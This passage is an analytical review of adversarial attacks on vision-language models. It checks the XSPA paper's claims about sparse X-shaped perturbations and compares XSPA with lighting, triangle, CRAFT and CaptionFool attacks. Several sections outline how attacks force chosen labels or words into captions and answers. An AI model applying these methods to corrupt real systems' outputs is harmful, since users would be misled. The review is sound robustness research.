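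That doesn't show whether someone who sees only the altered image would notice anything. Participants in the study knew to expect a change and watched it grow, which probably made them more sensitive than an ordinary viewer. Sen and colleagues acknowledge that a real inspector may not have the original. Their patterns also moved every value towards mid-grey, whereas XSPA can brighten one pixel and darken the next, and such changes may partly blend together.

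Botocan and colleagues used budgets of 4 to 16 pixels against CLIP, with no limit on the colours. These budgets fall between the sizes in these tests, one colour value and 96 pixels. A few such pixels might go unnoticed in foliage but be obvious in the sky.

The study also undermines the use of SSIM as a test of visibility. Sen and colleagues calculated SSIM at the point where people first noticed a change to the panda. The value for a uniform change to the whole image differed from the value for a dense adversarial attack, so no single score marked the limit of what people could see. This is compatible with the high correlation that Fezza and colleagues found, because their images ranged from unchanged in appearance to badly damaged, and a measure can rank such a wide range well without reliably showing where visibility begins.

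Hu and colleagues have not completed a human study of XSPA. In the revised appendix, they say that the evidence does not support calling the perturbations uniformly imperceptible, and they do not treat attack success as evidence of imperceptibility. They consider only "sparse" and "low-coverage" to be directly supported, though the paper's title still says "Imperceptible". Testing whether people notice the changes would take two experiments, one in which they compare each altered image with its original and one in which they see only the altered image.

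## How far accuracy falls in each task

Hu and colleagues measured how much the X harms classification, captioning and question answering on 300 COCO photographs, with 200 optimisation steps per image. They followed the protocol of Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) in *When Lighting Deceives*, who attacked the same four encoders and six text generators by changing the lighting of each scene.

The photographs are easy to classify. Liu and colleagues chose 30 of COCO's 80 categories and looked for images that show the object clearly. The supplement to *When Lighting Deceives* lists the categories, which include bananas, fire hydrants, stop signs and zebras. The encoders still choose among all 80 category names, and they are right on 93 to 98 per cent of clean images. Narrowly correct predictions are therefore less of a concern here than in Botocan and colleagues' tests, where CLIP was right on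 only 56 per cent.

### Classification on four encoders

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy with the X | Fall in points | Share of correct predictions lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 30.00% | 67.00 | 69% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 40.67% | 52.33 | 56% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 60.67% | 37.33 | 38% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 63.71% | 34.29 | 35% |

Hu and colleagues calculate attack success as 100 minus the accuracy after the attack, which gives 70 per cent for OpenCLIP. This includes images that the encoder got wrong before the attack, which were 3 per cent of the total for OpenCLIP and 7 per cent for OpenAI's CLIP. The last column of the table instead divides the fall in accuracy by the clean accuracy. The result is the minimum share of correct predictions that the X made wrong, because the X may also have corrected a few wrong ones.

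With 300 images, each accuracy under attack has a 95 per cent confidence interval of plus or minus five or six points. The gap between Meta-CLIP and EVA-CLIP could therefore be due to chance, but the falls in accuracy caused by the attack are too large to be.

These are probably white-box results. Hu and colleagues do not say whether they optimised the X separately for each encoder, but GPT-4o's average naturalness rating for the altered images differs between encoders, which suggests four separate sets of images. If so, the table shows how fragile each encoder is when the attacker has its weights, and only the captioning and question-answering results test whether the attack transfers to other models.

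Liu and colleagues suggested that encoders with more parameters might be slightly more resilient. EVA-CLIP, the largest of the four, loses the least accuracy to the X, and OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, the smallest, loses the most. But OpenAI's CLIP and Meta-CLIP have the same ViT-L/14 design and end up 20 points apart, so size cannot fully explain the differences. Training data may matter too.

Hu and colleagues also used Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influence a prediction. On clean photographs, it mostly highlighted the main object. After the attack, the highlighted area broke up or moved towards the background. The researchers show examples but do not measure the shift, and a similar pattern might appear whenever a classifier makes a mistake, so the heatmaps add little to the accuracy figures.

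### The lighting and shadow attacks

Hu and colleagues compared XSPA with three other attacks, none of them sparse. Natural Light Attack and Shadow Attack, both designed for traffic-sign recognition, add patches of light or shade. The third, Liu and colleagues' Illumination Transformation Attack (ITA), places three virtual lights, each with a position, brightness and radius, and uses a diffusion model to redraw the photograph under them. Gradients cannot pass through the redrawing, so an evolutionary search adjusts the 12 numbers that describe the lights, trying 20 settings in each of 200 rounds. The search takes about 40 GPU-minutes per image, whereas 100 steps of XSPA take about 12 seconds.

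The table below gives accuracy under each attack, including two rows that the XSPA paper leaves out. One is ITA with random lights, which Liu and colleagues ran as a control. The other is the Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attack (MSLA), from Zhao, Hu and colleagues' *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026). Five of its authors also worked on XSPA. MSLA overlays a half-transparent, single-colour triangle, and a genetic algorithm chooses the nine numbers that set its position, size, shape and colour.

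| Attack | OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Light Attack | 94% | 93% | 97% | 97% |
| Shadow Attack | 84% | 79% | 82% | 95% |
| ITA, random lights | 71% | 67% | 81% | 93% |
| ITA, optimised lights | 46% | 51% | 64% | 84% |
| XSPA | 30.00% | 40.67% | 60.67% | 63.71% |
| MSLA | 29% | 11% | 23% | 36% |

XSPA reduces accuracy more than ITA on all four encoders, although the difference on Meta-CLIP is only ten images. Natural Light Attack barely affects these encoders, so outperforming it means little. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the attacks work under different restrictions and call the comparison a reference instead of a like-for-like ranking. Saliency Top-k, which outperformed the X at the same pixel budget, is a fairer comparison.

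MSLA matches or beats XSPA on every encoder, although it sets only nine numbers and XSPA sets 4,596. But MSLA can change more of the image. Its largest triangle covers about 5.2 per cent of a square photograph, five times the area of the X, and the search can place it over the object. XSPA stands out mainly for how few pixels it changes, since it is not the most damaging attack on these photographs.

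The attack also affects which encoder looks weakest. The X-shaped perturbation damages OpenCLIP most, and the triangular one damages OpenAI's CLIP most. EVA-CLIP keeps the highest accuracy under XSPA, ITA and MSLA.

Hu and colleagues appear to have taken the clean scores and all the comparison scores from the earlier paper instead of rerunning the models. The numbers match in all three tasks, and both papers contain the same subtraction error. Both report that ITA lowered the caption score of one BLIP-2 version by 11.88 points, from 74.96 to 62.01, but the difference is 12.95.

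Every fall attributed to XSPA compares a new score with a previously published one. Zhao and colleagues state that they used the identical 300 images, whereas Hu and colleagues say only that they selected 300 images following the same protocol. A different selection would be unlikely to explain a 67-point fall in classification accuracy, but it could affect the smaller falls in the other tasks.

### The missing control with random colours

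Neither version of the XSPA paper includes, in its text or tables, a control with the same X drawn in random colours under the same magnitude bound. This control would show how much of the damage comes from optimising the colours.

In Liu and colleagues' tests, random lights alone reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy by 26 points, about half of the 51-point fall under optimised lights. For OpenAI's CLIP, they accounted for 26 of the 42 points lost. In question answering, random lights accounted for 14 of the 21 points that LLaVA-1.6 lost, but only 3 of the 21 that one version of BLIP-2 lost. A thin X of changed pixels probably disturbs a photograph less than redrawing the whole scene does, but nobody has measured how much less.

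For classification, the targeted results in the revised appendix largely make up for the missing control. In those tests, the X produced a label chosen in advance on 83 per cent of the images. Random colours might confuse an encoder, but they would very rarely produce one particular label out of 80. The caption and answer scores fall whenever the output gets worse for any reason, so an X in random colours might lower them too.

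### Steps, magnitude and two versions of the paper

On all four encoders, the attack's success rate rose quickly over the early optimisation steps and levelled off between about 150 and 200, so Hu and colleagues used 200 steps in the main experiment. A higher bound on the size of the colour changes also raised the success rate. Even at the lowest bound, where the rate was 23 per cent, OpenCLIP lost about a fifth of its correct predictions, after allowing for the 3 per cent of images it misclassifies without an attack.

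One result in the revised appendix does not fit this pattern. The X made OpenCLIP wrong on 86.78 per cent of the images after 100 steps, but on only 70 per cent after 200 steps in the main experiment. Other things being equal, fewer steps should have given a lower figure. Hu and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the two versions of their paper suggest a possible reason.

| | First version | Revised version |
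|---|---|---|
| Pixels changed | 1.76% at 224 × 224 | 1.04% at 384 × 384 |
| Accuracy on OpenCLIP, OpenAI CLIP and Meta-CLIP | 30.00%, 40.67%, 60.67% | The same |
| Accuracy on EVA-CLIP | 60.33% | 63.71% |
| Largest fall in caption score | 58.60 points | 58.60 points |
| Largest fall in answer score | 44.38 points | 44.25 points |
| Top-k comparison and judge calibration | No | Yes |

Three of the four accuracy figures are identical between the versions, although the image size and the pixel count differ. If Hu and colleagues had rerun the attack at the new size, they would be very unlikely to get exactly the same accuracy three times. Either the first version described the set-up wrongly, or the main results still come from 224-pixel images and only the appendix used 384-pixel ones. In the second case, the revised abstract combines a coverage of 1.04 per cent from one experiment with a 67-point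 fall from another.

A different image size could help explain the 86.78 per cent, but so could a different loss. The appendix attack aimed at a chosen label on every image, while the main experiment may have used the untargeted loss. The step size, the magnitude bound or the weights in the loss could also differ. Running the appendix settings for 200 steps, then changing one setting at a time, would identify the cause. Until then, 70 per cent is a poor guide to the most the X can achieve on this encoder.

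The new figure for EVA-CLIP, 63.71 per cent, does not match any whole number of correct answers on 300 images, since 191 correct gives 63.67 per cent and 192 gives 64.00 per cent. The result must therefore use a different number of images or some form of averaging.

### Results on other datasets

The revised version adds attacks on other image collections. Average success ranges from 51 per cent on the 300 COCO images to 95 per cent on ImageNet-1K. The COCO figure is the mean of the four success rates above, so it includes images that the encoders got wrong before the attack.

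The number of labels may account for part of this range. COCO has 80 labels, while ImageNet has 1,000, many of them for similar things such as related breeds of dog. In the earlier example, where "dog" led "cat" by 0.28 to 0.26, adding the label "wolf" with a score of 0.27 would halve the gap the attack must close. Confusing similar labels is also a less serious error, because mistaking one terrier for another changes the meaning of a scene much less than mistaking a dog for a bus.

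Errors made without any attack may also raise the ImageNet figure. The best model that Radford and colleagues tested got about 24 per cent of ImageNet images wrong. If the encoders here made as many errors and Hu and colleagues counted them as successes, the attack would account for only 71 of the 95 points. The attack would still have changed at least 93 per cent of the correct predictions, but the gap between COCO and ImageNet would mean less.

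It is unclear whether Hu and colleagues counted images that the encoders had already misclassified before the attack. Twelve of the results come from datasets of 1,000 images, where any percentage of the full dataset would be a multiple of 0.1 per cent, but eleven of the twelve are not. Hu and colleagues may have counted only the images that each encoder classified correctly before the attack, which would be a sensible measure but a different one from the COCO figure. Comparing the datasets would require the number of images behind each percentage and the clean accuracy on each dataset.

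### Captions and answers

GPT-4 scored the text generators' captions for consistency and their answers for correctness. The table gives the scores from the first version as percentages. InstructBLIP is a version of BLIP-2 trained to follow instructions.

| Model | Image encoder | Captions, clean | Captions, with the X | Answers, clean | Answers, with the X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 78.60 | 46.40 | 68.00 | 47.45 |
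| LLaVA-1.6 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 72.10 | 44.20 | 64.00 | 48.87 |
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 70.20 | 11.60 | 45.00 | 14.29 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-L) | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.10 | 21.90 | 63.00 | 18.62 |
| BLIP-2 (ViT-G) | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 74.96 | 59.00 | 54.00 | 19.72 |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 76.50 | 40.90 | 68.00 | 43.67 |

Caption scores fall by 16 to 59 points and answer scores by 15 to 44. OpenFlamingo and the ViT-L version of BLIP-2 lose about 70 per cent or more of their clean scores in both tasks. The two LLaVA models lose about 40 per cent of their caption scores and 24 to 30 per cent of their answer scores.

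In question answering, XSPA's advantage over ITA seems to be connected with BLIP-2 rather than with one family of encoders. XSPA lowers the answer scores of the two BLIP-2 versions by 19 and 13 points more than ITA does, although they use different encoders. For InstructBLIP, which uses EVA-CLIP, the difference is only 0.33 points. Hu and colleagues conclude that XSPA's advantage over the other attacks is clearest on models based on EVA-CLIP, but this depends on mistakenly grouping OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 (ViT-L) with those models. The table above uses the correct grouping from Liu and colleagues.

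The two BLIP-2 versions use the same language model, so comparing them should show the effect of the encoder. Under attack, their answer scores are almost equal, at 18.62 and 19.72, but their caption scores are 37 points apart. The ViT-G version still produces fairly consistent captions while losing nearly two thirds of its answer score. Perhaps the X leaves the main object recognisable but disturbs details needed to answer the questions, such as colours and numbers. Sorting the wrong answers by question type would test this, but Hu and colleagues do not report that.

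According to Zhao and colleagues, MSLA reduces answer scores to between 3 and 26 per cent, lower than XSPA does on all six models. XSPA produces lower caption scores than MSLA on every model except BLIP-2 (ViT-G), so an attack that does more damage in one task may do less in another.

It is also unclear how many questions the answer scores are based on. Five of the six scores with the X don't match any whole number of correct answers out of 300, while all of the reused clean scores are whole percentages. Hu and colleagues may have asked more than one question about some images, or left out answers that GPT-4 could not score. Either choice could make the questions for the attacked images slightly harder or easier than those for the clean images.

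### How far to trust the GPT-4 scores

An LLM judge is a language model that scores text under a fixed set of instructions. It can treat "a puppy on a couch" and "a small dog on a sofa" as equivalent, which a count of matching words would miss. The percentages in *When Lighting Deceives* are converted scores, according to its supplement. Hu and colleagues use a scale of 0 to 30 for captions in their check of the judge. If the main experiment used the same scale, OpenFlamingo's 11.60 per cent is an average score of about 3.5 out of 30, not the share of its captions that were right.

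For the check, Hu and colleagues took 30 clean and 30 attacked outputs from LLaVA-1.5 in each task and had both GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini score them under the same instructions. On answers, the two judges gave the same verdict in 93.3 per cent of cases, or 56 out of 60. Some of that agreement would happen by chance, because two judges who both accept most answers will often agree without looking at them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

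κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.815 implies that the judges would have agreed on about 64 per cent of answers by chance. Their actual agreement was about four fifths of the way from chance to perfect agreement. This is good, but with only 60 answers, the 95 per cent confidence interval for kappa runs from 0.526 to 1.

GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini agreed much less on captions. The correlation between their scores was 0.580, and the intraclass correlation was only 0.301 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.120 to 0.443). The intraclass correlation is lower because it also falls when one judge consistently gives higher scores. If one judge gives three captions 20, 22 and 24 points and the other gives them 17, 19 and 21, the ordinary correlation is 1 but the intraclass correlation is 0.47. GPT-4's scores were higher than GPT-4o-mini's by an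 average of 3.283 points out of 30, or about 11 percentage points.

If one judge consistently gives higher scores than another, that difference cancels out when each judge scores both the clean and the attacked captions. Averaging over 300 images also reduces the effect of random disagreement over single captions. Weak agreement between the judges therefore does not invalidate a large average fall, but it makes the score of any single caption unreliable.

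Agreement between two OpenAI models also cannot show that either is right, because both may make the same mistakes. Hu and colleagues have no human ratings yet. They treat the caption scores as secondary evidence and say they avoid relying on them alone to claim transfer between tasks.

Their clean caption scores apparently come from the earlier paper, which adds another uncertainty. OpenAI has released several versions of GPT-4, and if the two groups used different ones, any difference in how generously those versions score captions would affect the measured fall. A difference as large as that between GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini would account for about two thirds of the 16-point fall for BLIP-2 (ViT-G), but less than a fifth of the 58.6-point fall for OpenFlamingo.

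## Whether the tasks fail together on the same image

The falls in classification, caption and answer scores are averages calculated separately for each task, so they don't show whether the photographs that the classifier gets wrong also receive wrong captions and answers. Hu and colleagues present XSPA as a test of whether a small perturbation could spread through features shared by several tasks and cause correlated failures. Such failures would be harder to catch than separate ones, because comparing the outputs of two models would not reveal a mistake that both make.

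### Four claims about failure across tasks

Suppose an attacker alters a photograph of a dog to make models mistake it for a cat. The claim "the attack works across tasks" could then mean any of four things.

| Claim | Example of evidence |
|---|---|
| Each task gets worse on average | Over many photographs, there are more wrong labels, worse captions and more wrong answers |
| The same image fails in every task | The dog photograph gets the label "bus", a caption about a man on a bench, and a wrong answer about the colour of the fur |
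| The failures share a direction | The label, the caption and the answer all say "fox" |
| Every task gives the attacker's chosen content | The label, the caption and the answer all say "cat" |

Each claim in the table is stronger than the one above it, and average scores are direct evidence only about the first. If three tasks each fail on 50 of 100 images, they may all fail on the same 50. If the classifier instead fails on the first 50 and the captioner on the other 50, no image fails all three tasks, regardless of where question answering fails. If the failures are independent, the joint rate is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5 per cent. The averages are the same in all three cases.

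The published XSPA scores allow a similarly wide range of overlap between failures. OpenCLIP mislabelled 70 per cent of the altered images, and LLaVA-1.5 answered about 52.5 per cent of the questions wrongly. If both models saw the same altered images and each image had one question, both would be wrong on between 22.5 and 52.5 per cent of them. If their errors were independent, the figure would be about 37 per cent. Captions cannot be included because the caption score measures average quality rather than the number of wrong captions.

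### The chosen content on 214 images

In their revised appendix, Hu and colleagues directly test the strongest of the four claims. They take the altered images from one run of the comparison between the X and saliency Top-k, caption them with BLIP-2, and ask LLaVA-1.6 questions about them. They chose a target label and target answers for each image in advance.

An image counts only if the attack has something to achieve on it. For the clean image, the model's caption must not already mention the target category, and its answers must lack at least one target answer. Of the 300 images, 214 qualify.

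| Where the chosen content appeared | X | Saliency Top-k |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier's label | 177 (82.7%) | 203 (94.9%) |
| Caption | 0 | 0 |
| At least one eligible answer | 9 (4.2%) | 8 (3.7%) |
| Every eligible answer | 3 (1.4%) | 3 (1.4%) |
| All three tasks | 0 | 0 |

With no successes in 214 attempts, the one-sided 95 per cent upper limit for the joint rate is about 1.4 per cent. Hu and colleagues conclude that the result does not support a claim that targeted failures are correlated across the three tasks. The numbers justify this considerable retreat from the paper's opening argument.

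Top-k reached the target label on the surrogate for 26 more images than the X did, but it produced no more target captions and one fewer image with a target answer. Too little success on the surrogate therefore does not explain why the chosen content fails to reach the text.

Even the nine images with a target answer may overstate the effect, because a disturbed model can give the chosen colour or number by accident. Without a control using random colours, we can't tell how many of the nine were due to the attack's targeting rather than chance.

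The test is less informative about the weaker claims. It counts a caption only if the target category appears, so a caption that calls a dog a bench scores the same as an accurate one. It also can't measure correlation, because when the caption count is zero the joint count must be zero too, however closely the classifier's failures match those in question answering. It would be more useful to know how many of the nine images with a target answer were also among the 177 with the target label. If the two outcomes were independent, the expected number would be seven or eight. Hu and colleagues keep a record for each image, so they could report this number, and could also count the images on which the label, caption and answer are all wrong, whether or not they name the target.

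The choice of captioner also matters. BLIP-2 with the ViT-G encoder, which appears to be the version used here, lost only 16 points in the main caption results, the smallest drop among the six generators. OpenFlamingo lost almost 59, so the same test on that model might not have given a result of zero.

### Do the tasks share an encoder, and what does the attack do to it?

The case for expecting joint failure has four steps:

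1. The tasks use a common image encoder.
2. The perturbation shifts the features that the encoder produces.
3. The text generators read the shifted features.
4. The tasks therefore tend to fail on the same images.

The first step is false for the 214-image test, because the three tasks ran on three encoders with different weights. Hu and colleagues computed the perturbations on OpenCLIP ViT-B/16, while BLIP-2 uses EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 and LLaVA-1.6 uses OpenAI's CLIP ViT-L/14. The test therefore combines two questions, whether the perturbation transfers to another encoder and whether it then changes the generated text.

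The tables of caption and answer scores do not name their surrogate, so it is less clear which encoders the main results compare. The ablation studies list OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 as the default, so it is the most likely surrogate. But caption scores fell most on OpenFlamingo and BLIP-2 (ViT-L), which both use CLIP ViT-L/14. If CLIP ViT-L/14 was the surrogate, these two models were attacked through their own encoder, and their results are much weaker evidence of transfer. The pattern is only suggestive, because the LLaVA models use a version of the same encoder and their scores fell by about half as much.

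*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to doubt that separately trained encoders share enough features to fail alike. Its search started from a blank white image of 224 by 224 pixels and changed one colour value at a time, keeping a change only if it brought the image closer to a chosen text. After 50,000 attempts, it had changed about 440 of the 150,528 colour values, and the result looked like a white page with a few coloured dots.

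OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 ranked the chosen label first out of 1,000 for 94 per cent of the targets. With the same images, OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 did so only 1.1 per cent of the time, and DINOv3, an encoder trained on images without text, 0.6 per cent. Guessing would give 0.1 per cent. The two OpenCLIP encoders therefore shared almost none of the vulnerability, although they differ mainly in the size of the square patches into which they divide an image.

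XSPA is more likely to transfer because it uses momentum and random resizing, which Gupta and colleagues' search does not, and starts from a real photograph. Still, Hu and colleagues could run the 214 altered images through EVA-CLIP and CLIP ViT-L/14 as plain classifiers to find where the chosen content gets lost. If the target label disappears there, the content is lost between the encoders; otherwise, between the encoder and the text.

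The perturbation almost certainly shifts the surrogate's features, since the label changed on most images, but it is less clear what the shifted features represent. Gupta and colleagues' dotted images matched their target texts with an average cosine of 0.33, higher than the 0.27 for real photographs of the same things. When they blended a dotted image with a photograph of its target, the score often dropped sharply, then recovered as the blend approached the photograph. We would expect a smaller drop if the dots and the photograph supplied the same kind of evidence. A high score for "cat" on the surrogate therefore does not mean that another network will detect cat-like features in the image.

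The Grad-CAM heatmaps of XSPA's images are weak evidence that the tasks fail together, because they cover only the classifier. They would also have to show that the captioner stops focusing on the same object in the same image, and a count of such cases across all 300 images would be more convincing than selected examples.

### When one model does every task

Some models perform several tasks with one set of weights and switch between them according to a written instruction. They satisfy the first step of the argument by design, so they are useful for testing the rest. *One Object, Multiple Lies* (Zhao, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for this purpose called CrossVLAD, which contains 3,000 COCO photographs and 79 planned changes between related categories, such as bicycle to motorcycle.

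An attack has to change one object into the target category in four tasks:

- The caption must name the target category and leave out the original one.
- In object detection, the model must find an object of the target category where the original object is.
- When asked what a marked region contains, the model must name the target category.
- When asked to locate the target category, it must point to the original object.

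CRAFT is a dense, white-box attack that may change every colour value by up to 16/255. It moves the features of the patch tokens covering the object towards the target category's text and away from other categories' texts. The main measure is the share of images on which the attack succeeds on all four tasks, so it tests the claim that every task gives the attacker's chosen content.

The table compares the joint rate with the product of the four separate rates, which is what independent failures would give.

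| Model | Caption | Detection | Region label | Location | All four, if independent | All four, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florence-2 | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 23.8% | 47.1% |
| OFA | 39.4% | 31.9% | 43.5% | 42.6% | 2.3% | 28.6% |
| UnifiedIO-2 | 66.2% | 53.1% | 68.6% | 52.5% | 12.7% | 48.5% |

The tasks fail on the same image far more often than they would by chance. On Florence-2, all the tasks fail together about twice as often as they would if their failures were independent. This joint failure rate cannot exceed 56.5 per cent, the lowest of the tasks' separate failure rates.

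The UnifiedIO-2 figures cannot all be right. Zhao and colleagues report that at least three tasks succeeded on 65.2 per cent of images and all four on 48.5 per cent. This implies an average of at least 2.44 successes per image, but the four separate success rates add up to only 2.40. The Florence-2 figures pass the same check comfortably and are safer to rely on.

Overlap alone does not prove that shared features are the cause, because some images are easier to attack than others. Suppose three tasks each fail 90 per cent of the time on an easy half of the photographs and 10 per cent of the time on a hard half. Each task fails on half the images overall, so multiplying the three averages gives a joint failure rate of 12.5 per cent. The actual rate is 36.5 per cent, nearly three times as high, even if one task's failure on a photograph has no effect on the others. Difficulty does vary in CrossVLAD,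 where changing one animal into another generally worked more often than changing furniture into electronics. A fairer baseline would be how often separate perturbations, one for each task, all succeed on the same photograph.

Zhao and colleagues ran attacks on Florence-2 that each targeted a single task. Although they were studying transfer, their results are the clearest evidence that a shared encoder is not enough to make tasks fail together on the same image.

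| Attack aimed at | Caption | Detection | Region label | Location | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 93.5% | 24.1% | 34.6% | 29.6% | 21.3% |
| Detection | 45.1% | 82.7% | 68.3% | 51.8% | 31.6% |
| Region label | 52.3% | 54.8% | 70.3% | 72.4% | 42.0% |
| Location | 24.4% | 25.7% | 27.7% | 73.6% | 15.3% |
| All tasks (CRAFT) | 76.5% | 56.5% | 84.9% | 64.9% | 47.1% |

An attack aimed at the caption almost always produced the chosen caption, but it left each of the other tasks unchanged on about two thirds of the images or more. Only the instruction differed between tasks, while the encoder, weights and altered image stayed the same. The perturbation presumably acted through a part of the model's computation that the other tasks hardly use. When detection did change, though, all four tasks usually changed, since detection changed on 24.1% of images and all four tasks changed on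 21.3%. Failures were therefore strongly correlated across tasks, although they were still mostly confined to captioning.

The attack aimed at region labels transferred to other tasks much better, and was slightly more successful against location than against region labeling itself. Labeling a region depends directly on identifying the object, which the other tasks also require. This suggests that an attack transfers when it changes how the model represents the object, but not when it exploits how the model produces one kind of output.

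The joint rate also depends on which features the attack targets. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the tokens covering the object with features of the whole image, CRAFT's joint rate fell from 47.1 to 15.0 per cent. XSPA's loss uses a single vector for the whole image, which on this evidence is the weaker choice for attacking several tasks at once. XSPA also pushes the features away from the original category. Compared with using only the target text, doing this raised the joint rate from 17.0 to 25.7 per cent with whole-image features but lowered it from 46.0 to 32.8 per cent with the object's tokens.

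Lin, Dong and colleagues (2026) also focus on the object in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*. They attack the same three models on the same four tasks and confine the changes to a box around the object. They keep a population of candidate perturbations instead of following a single gradient path, and report more joint successes than attacks aimed at single tasks. Leaving the background untouched makes the attack more local, but it is hardly sparse, because objects in CrossVLAD cover 10 to 50 per cent of the image, compared with 1 to 2 per cent for XSPA's X.

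Nobody seems to have run a sparse attack on CrossVLAD. The benchmark shows that one image can make a model output the attacker's chosen content in four tasks when the attacker has the model's weights and can change a large area of the image. These conditions are the furthest from XSPA's.

### Forcing a word through the captioner

Changing about 1 per cent of the pixels can be enough to control a caption, at least for one model, even though XSPA's images produced no target captions. *CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) attacked BLIP, the predecessor of BLIP-2, by changing seven 16-by-16-pixel squares of a 384-by-384 image. That is 1,792 pixels, or 1.2 per cent, compared with XSPA's 1,532 at the same resolution.

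The attack is universal, meaning that one set of squares and colours is meant to work on any photograph. Parekh computed it as follows:

1. Take a small batch of photographs and find the squares that receive the most attention in each.
2. Choose the squares that appear most often in these lists, and use the same ones for every photograph.
3. Calculate how unlikely the captioner finds a sentence of the form "a picture of a balloon" when it sees the altered photographs.
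4. Adjust the colours in the squares to make that sentence more likely, with a small extra term that draws attention to the squares.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for 150 rounds.

Parekh then tested the result on 50 new COCO photographs. For eleven harmless words, among them "balloon", "pillow" and "wires", seven squares succeeded on 86 to 100 per cent of the photographs, averaging 94 per cent. Three squares were much less reliable, with success rates from 10 per cent for "wires" to 80 per cent for "bottle". Parekh gives their average as 52 per cent, but the listed results average 46 per cent.

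Parekh describes the words as absent from COCO's training captions, which would make the result more impressive. That claim is hard to believe of "bottle" and "cake", both COCO object categories. But "embonpoint" and "eschew" are unlikely in any caption, and seven squares forced each of them 94 per cent of the time.

The comparison with XSPA needs care because the captioners and the attacks both differ. Parekh used the captioner's own gradients, stated no limit on the colour changes, and filled whole squares. XSPA used another model's gradients, limited each change to a quarter of the range, and drew thin lines. Together, the two results show that the number of pixels does not explain XSPA's failure to introduce its targets. The most plausible explanation is that XSPA lacked access to the captioner's gradients. This could be tested by keeping XSPA's X shape and colour limit but taking the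 gradient from BLIP-2.

The arrangement of the changed pixels also made a large difference in Parekh's tests. With scattered pixels, the "balloon" attack succeeded on 76 per cent of photographs when it changed 30,000 pixels, about 20 per cent of the image, and on 98 per cent when it changed 40,000. For "cake", the figures were 82 and 96 per cent. The scattered attack needed roughly twenty times as many pixels as the seven squares, although Parekh used somewhat different settings for it.

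This is the reverse of what Botocan and colleagues found on CLIP, where 16 scattered pixels worked better than a solid block. The different pixel budgets may explain this. An attacker who fills a square controls everything that goes into its patch token, while 30,000 pixels spread over 576 squares change only about 52 of the 256 pixels in each. A universal attack has to work whatever the unchanged pixels show, so fully controlling a few tokens probably helps more than partly controlling many.

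Parekh tested only captioning in *CaptionFool*, so the paper doesn't show whether other tasks fail on the same image. The CrossVLAD results give a reason not to assume that they do, because attacking Florence-2 through the caption alone usually left the other tasks intact.

### Blocks that carry their target from CLIP to text

Attacks computed on CLIP can put chosen content into generated text if they change a larger, solid area of the image. *Attacks on Multimodal Models* (Iablochnikov and Rogachev, 2024) reports training square blocks on CLIP encoders so that a photograph carrying the block would get a chosen label. A block of 64 by 64 pixels would cover 3.6 per cent of a 336-by-336 image. In a further test, blocks trained on LLaVA-1.5's own encoder were placed at random positions on 25 images, which LLaVA-1.5 was asked to describe. The descriptions named the target in about 60 per cent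 of cases.

The sample is small. Iablochnikov and Rogachev also write that the results for "cake" were the same as for a control block, but according to their chart's caption, a block showing a real pie scored zero. Without knowing which control they mean, readers can't tell how much the training added for that word.

A model can also name the target as an extra object while still recognising the original one. In one of their examples, LLaVA-1.5 was given a photograph of a piano with a "cake" block on it and described a wooden piano with a cake on top. This description would count as a success in Hu and colleagues' test, which checks only whether the target appears, but not under CrossVLAD, because the original object is still there.

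The trained blocks often contain readable fragments of the target word or recognisable parts of the object. This may be why they transfer to a different encoder better than coloured dots on a white page do. Any encoder that can read the word or recognise the object will respond to such a block, whereas a pattern that exploits the peculiarities of one network will not work on another. A block trained on ViT-B/16 to produce the label "Homer Simpson" succeeded on 85 per cent of images with that encoder and 65 per cent with ViT-L/14. For "cake", success fell from 81 to 39 per cent, still above the 17 per cent that an ordinary picture of a cake achieved on ViT-L/14.

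*Wearable Logo, Silent Hijack* (2026) provides newer and broader evidence of the same kind, using a logo-shaped attack on ordinary photographs and infrared images. It reuses images optimised for classification, unchanged, on the same six text generators as XSPA. On the ordinary photographs, the chosen object appeared in an average of 29.9 per cent of captions and 23.4 per cent of answers to questions about what the image shows. On infrared images, the rates were 41.1 and 47.3 per cent.

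XSPA's zero is therefore not a general limit on attacks that start from a classifier. But these figures are also separate averages for each task, so the caption and the answer could both name the chosen object on anywhere from none to 23.4 per cent of the ordinary photographs.

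## Whether the effect survives resizing, defences and newer models

An attacker may control every pixel of an image file, but the encoder usually receives a processed copy. Websites shrink and compress photographs, and the model's software then resizes them again. Each step can weaken a perturbation that depends on the exact values of a few pixels. Defences either process the image deliberately to weaken the perturbation or change the encoder so that the perturbation has less effect.

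### What ordinary processing does to a few pixels

When software shrinks an image by averaging two-by-two blocks of pixels, a single pixel changed by 0.25, the limit in XSPA, leaves a change of about 0.06. A diagonal line two pixels wide keeps more of its change because it fills three quarters of some blocks and one quarter of their neighbours. If all its pixels change by 0.25 in the same direction, those blocks change by about 0.19 and 0.06. If the changes differ in sign, they partly cancel.

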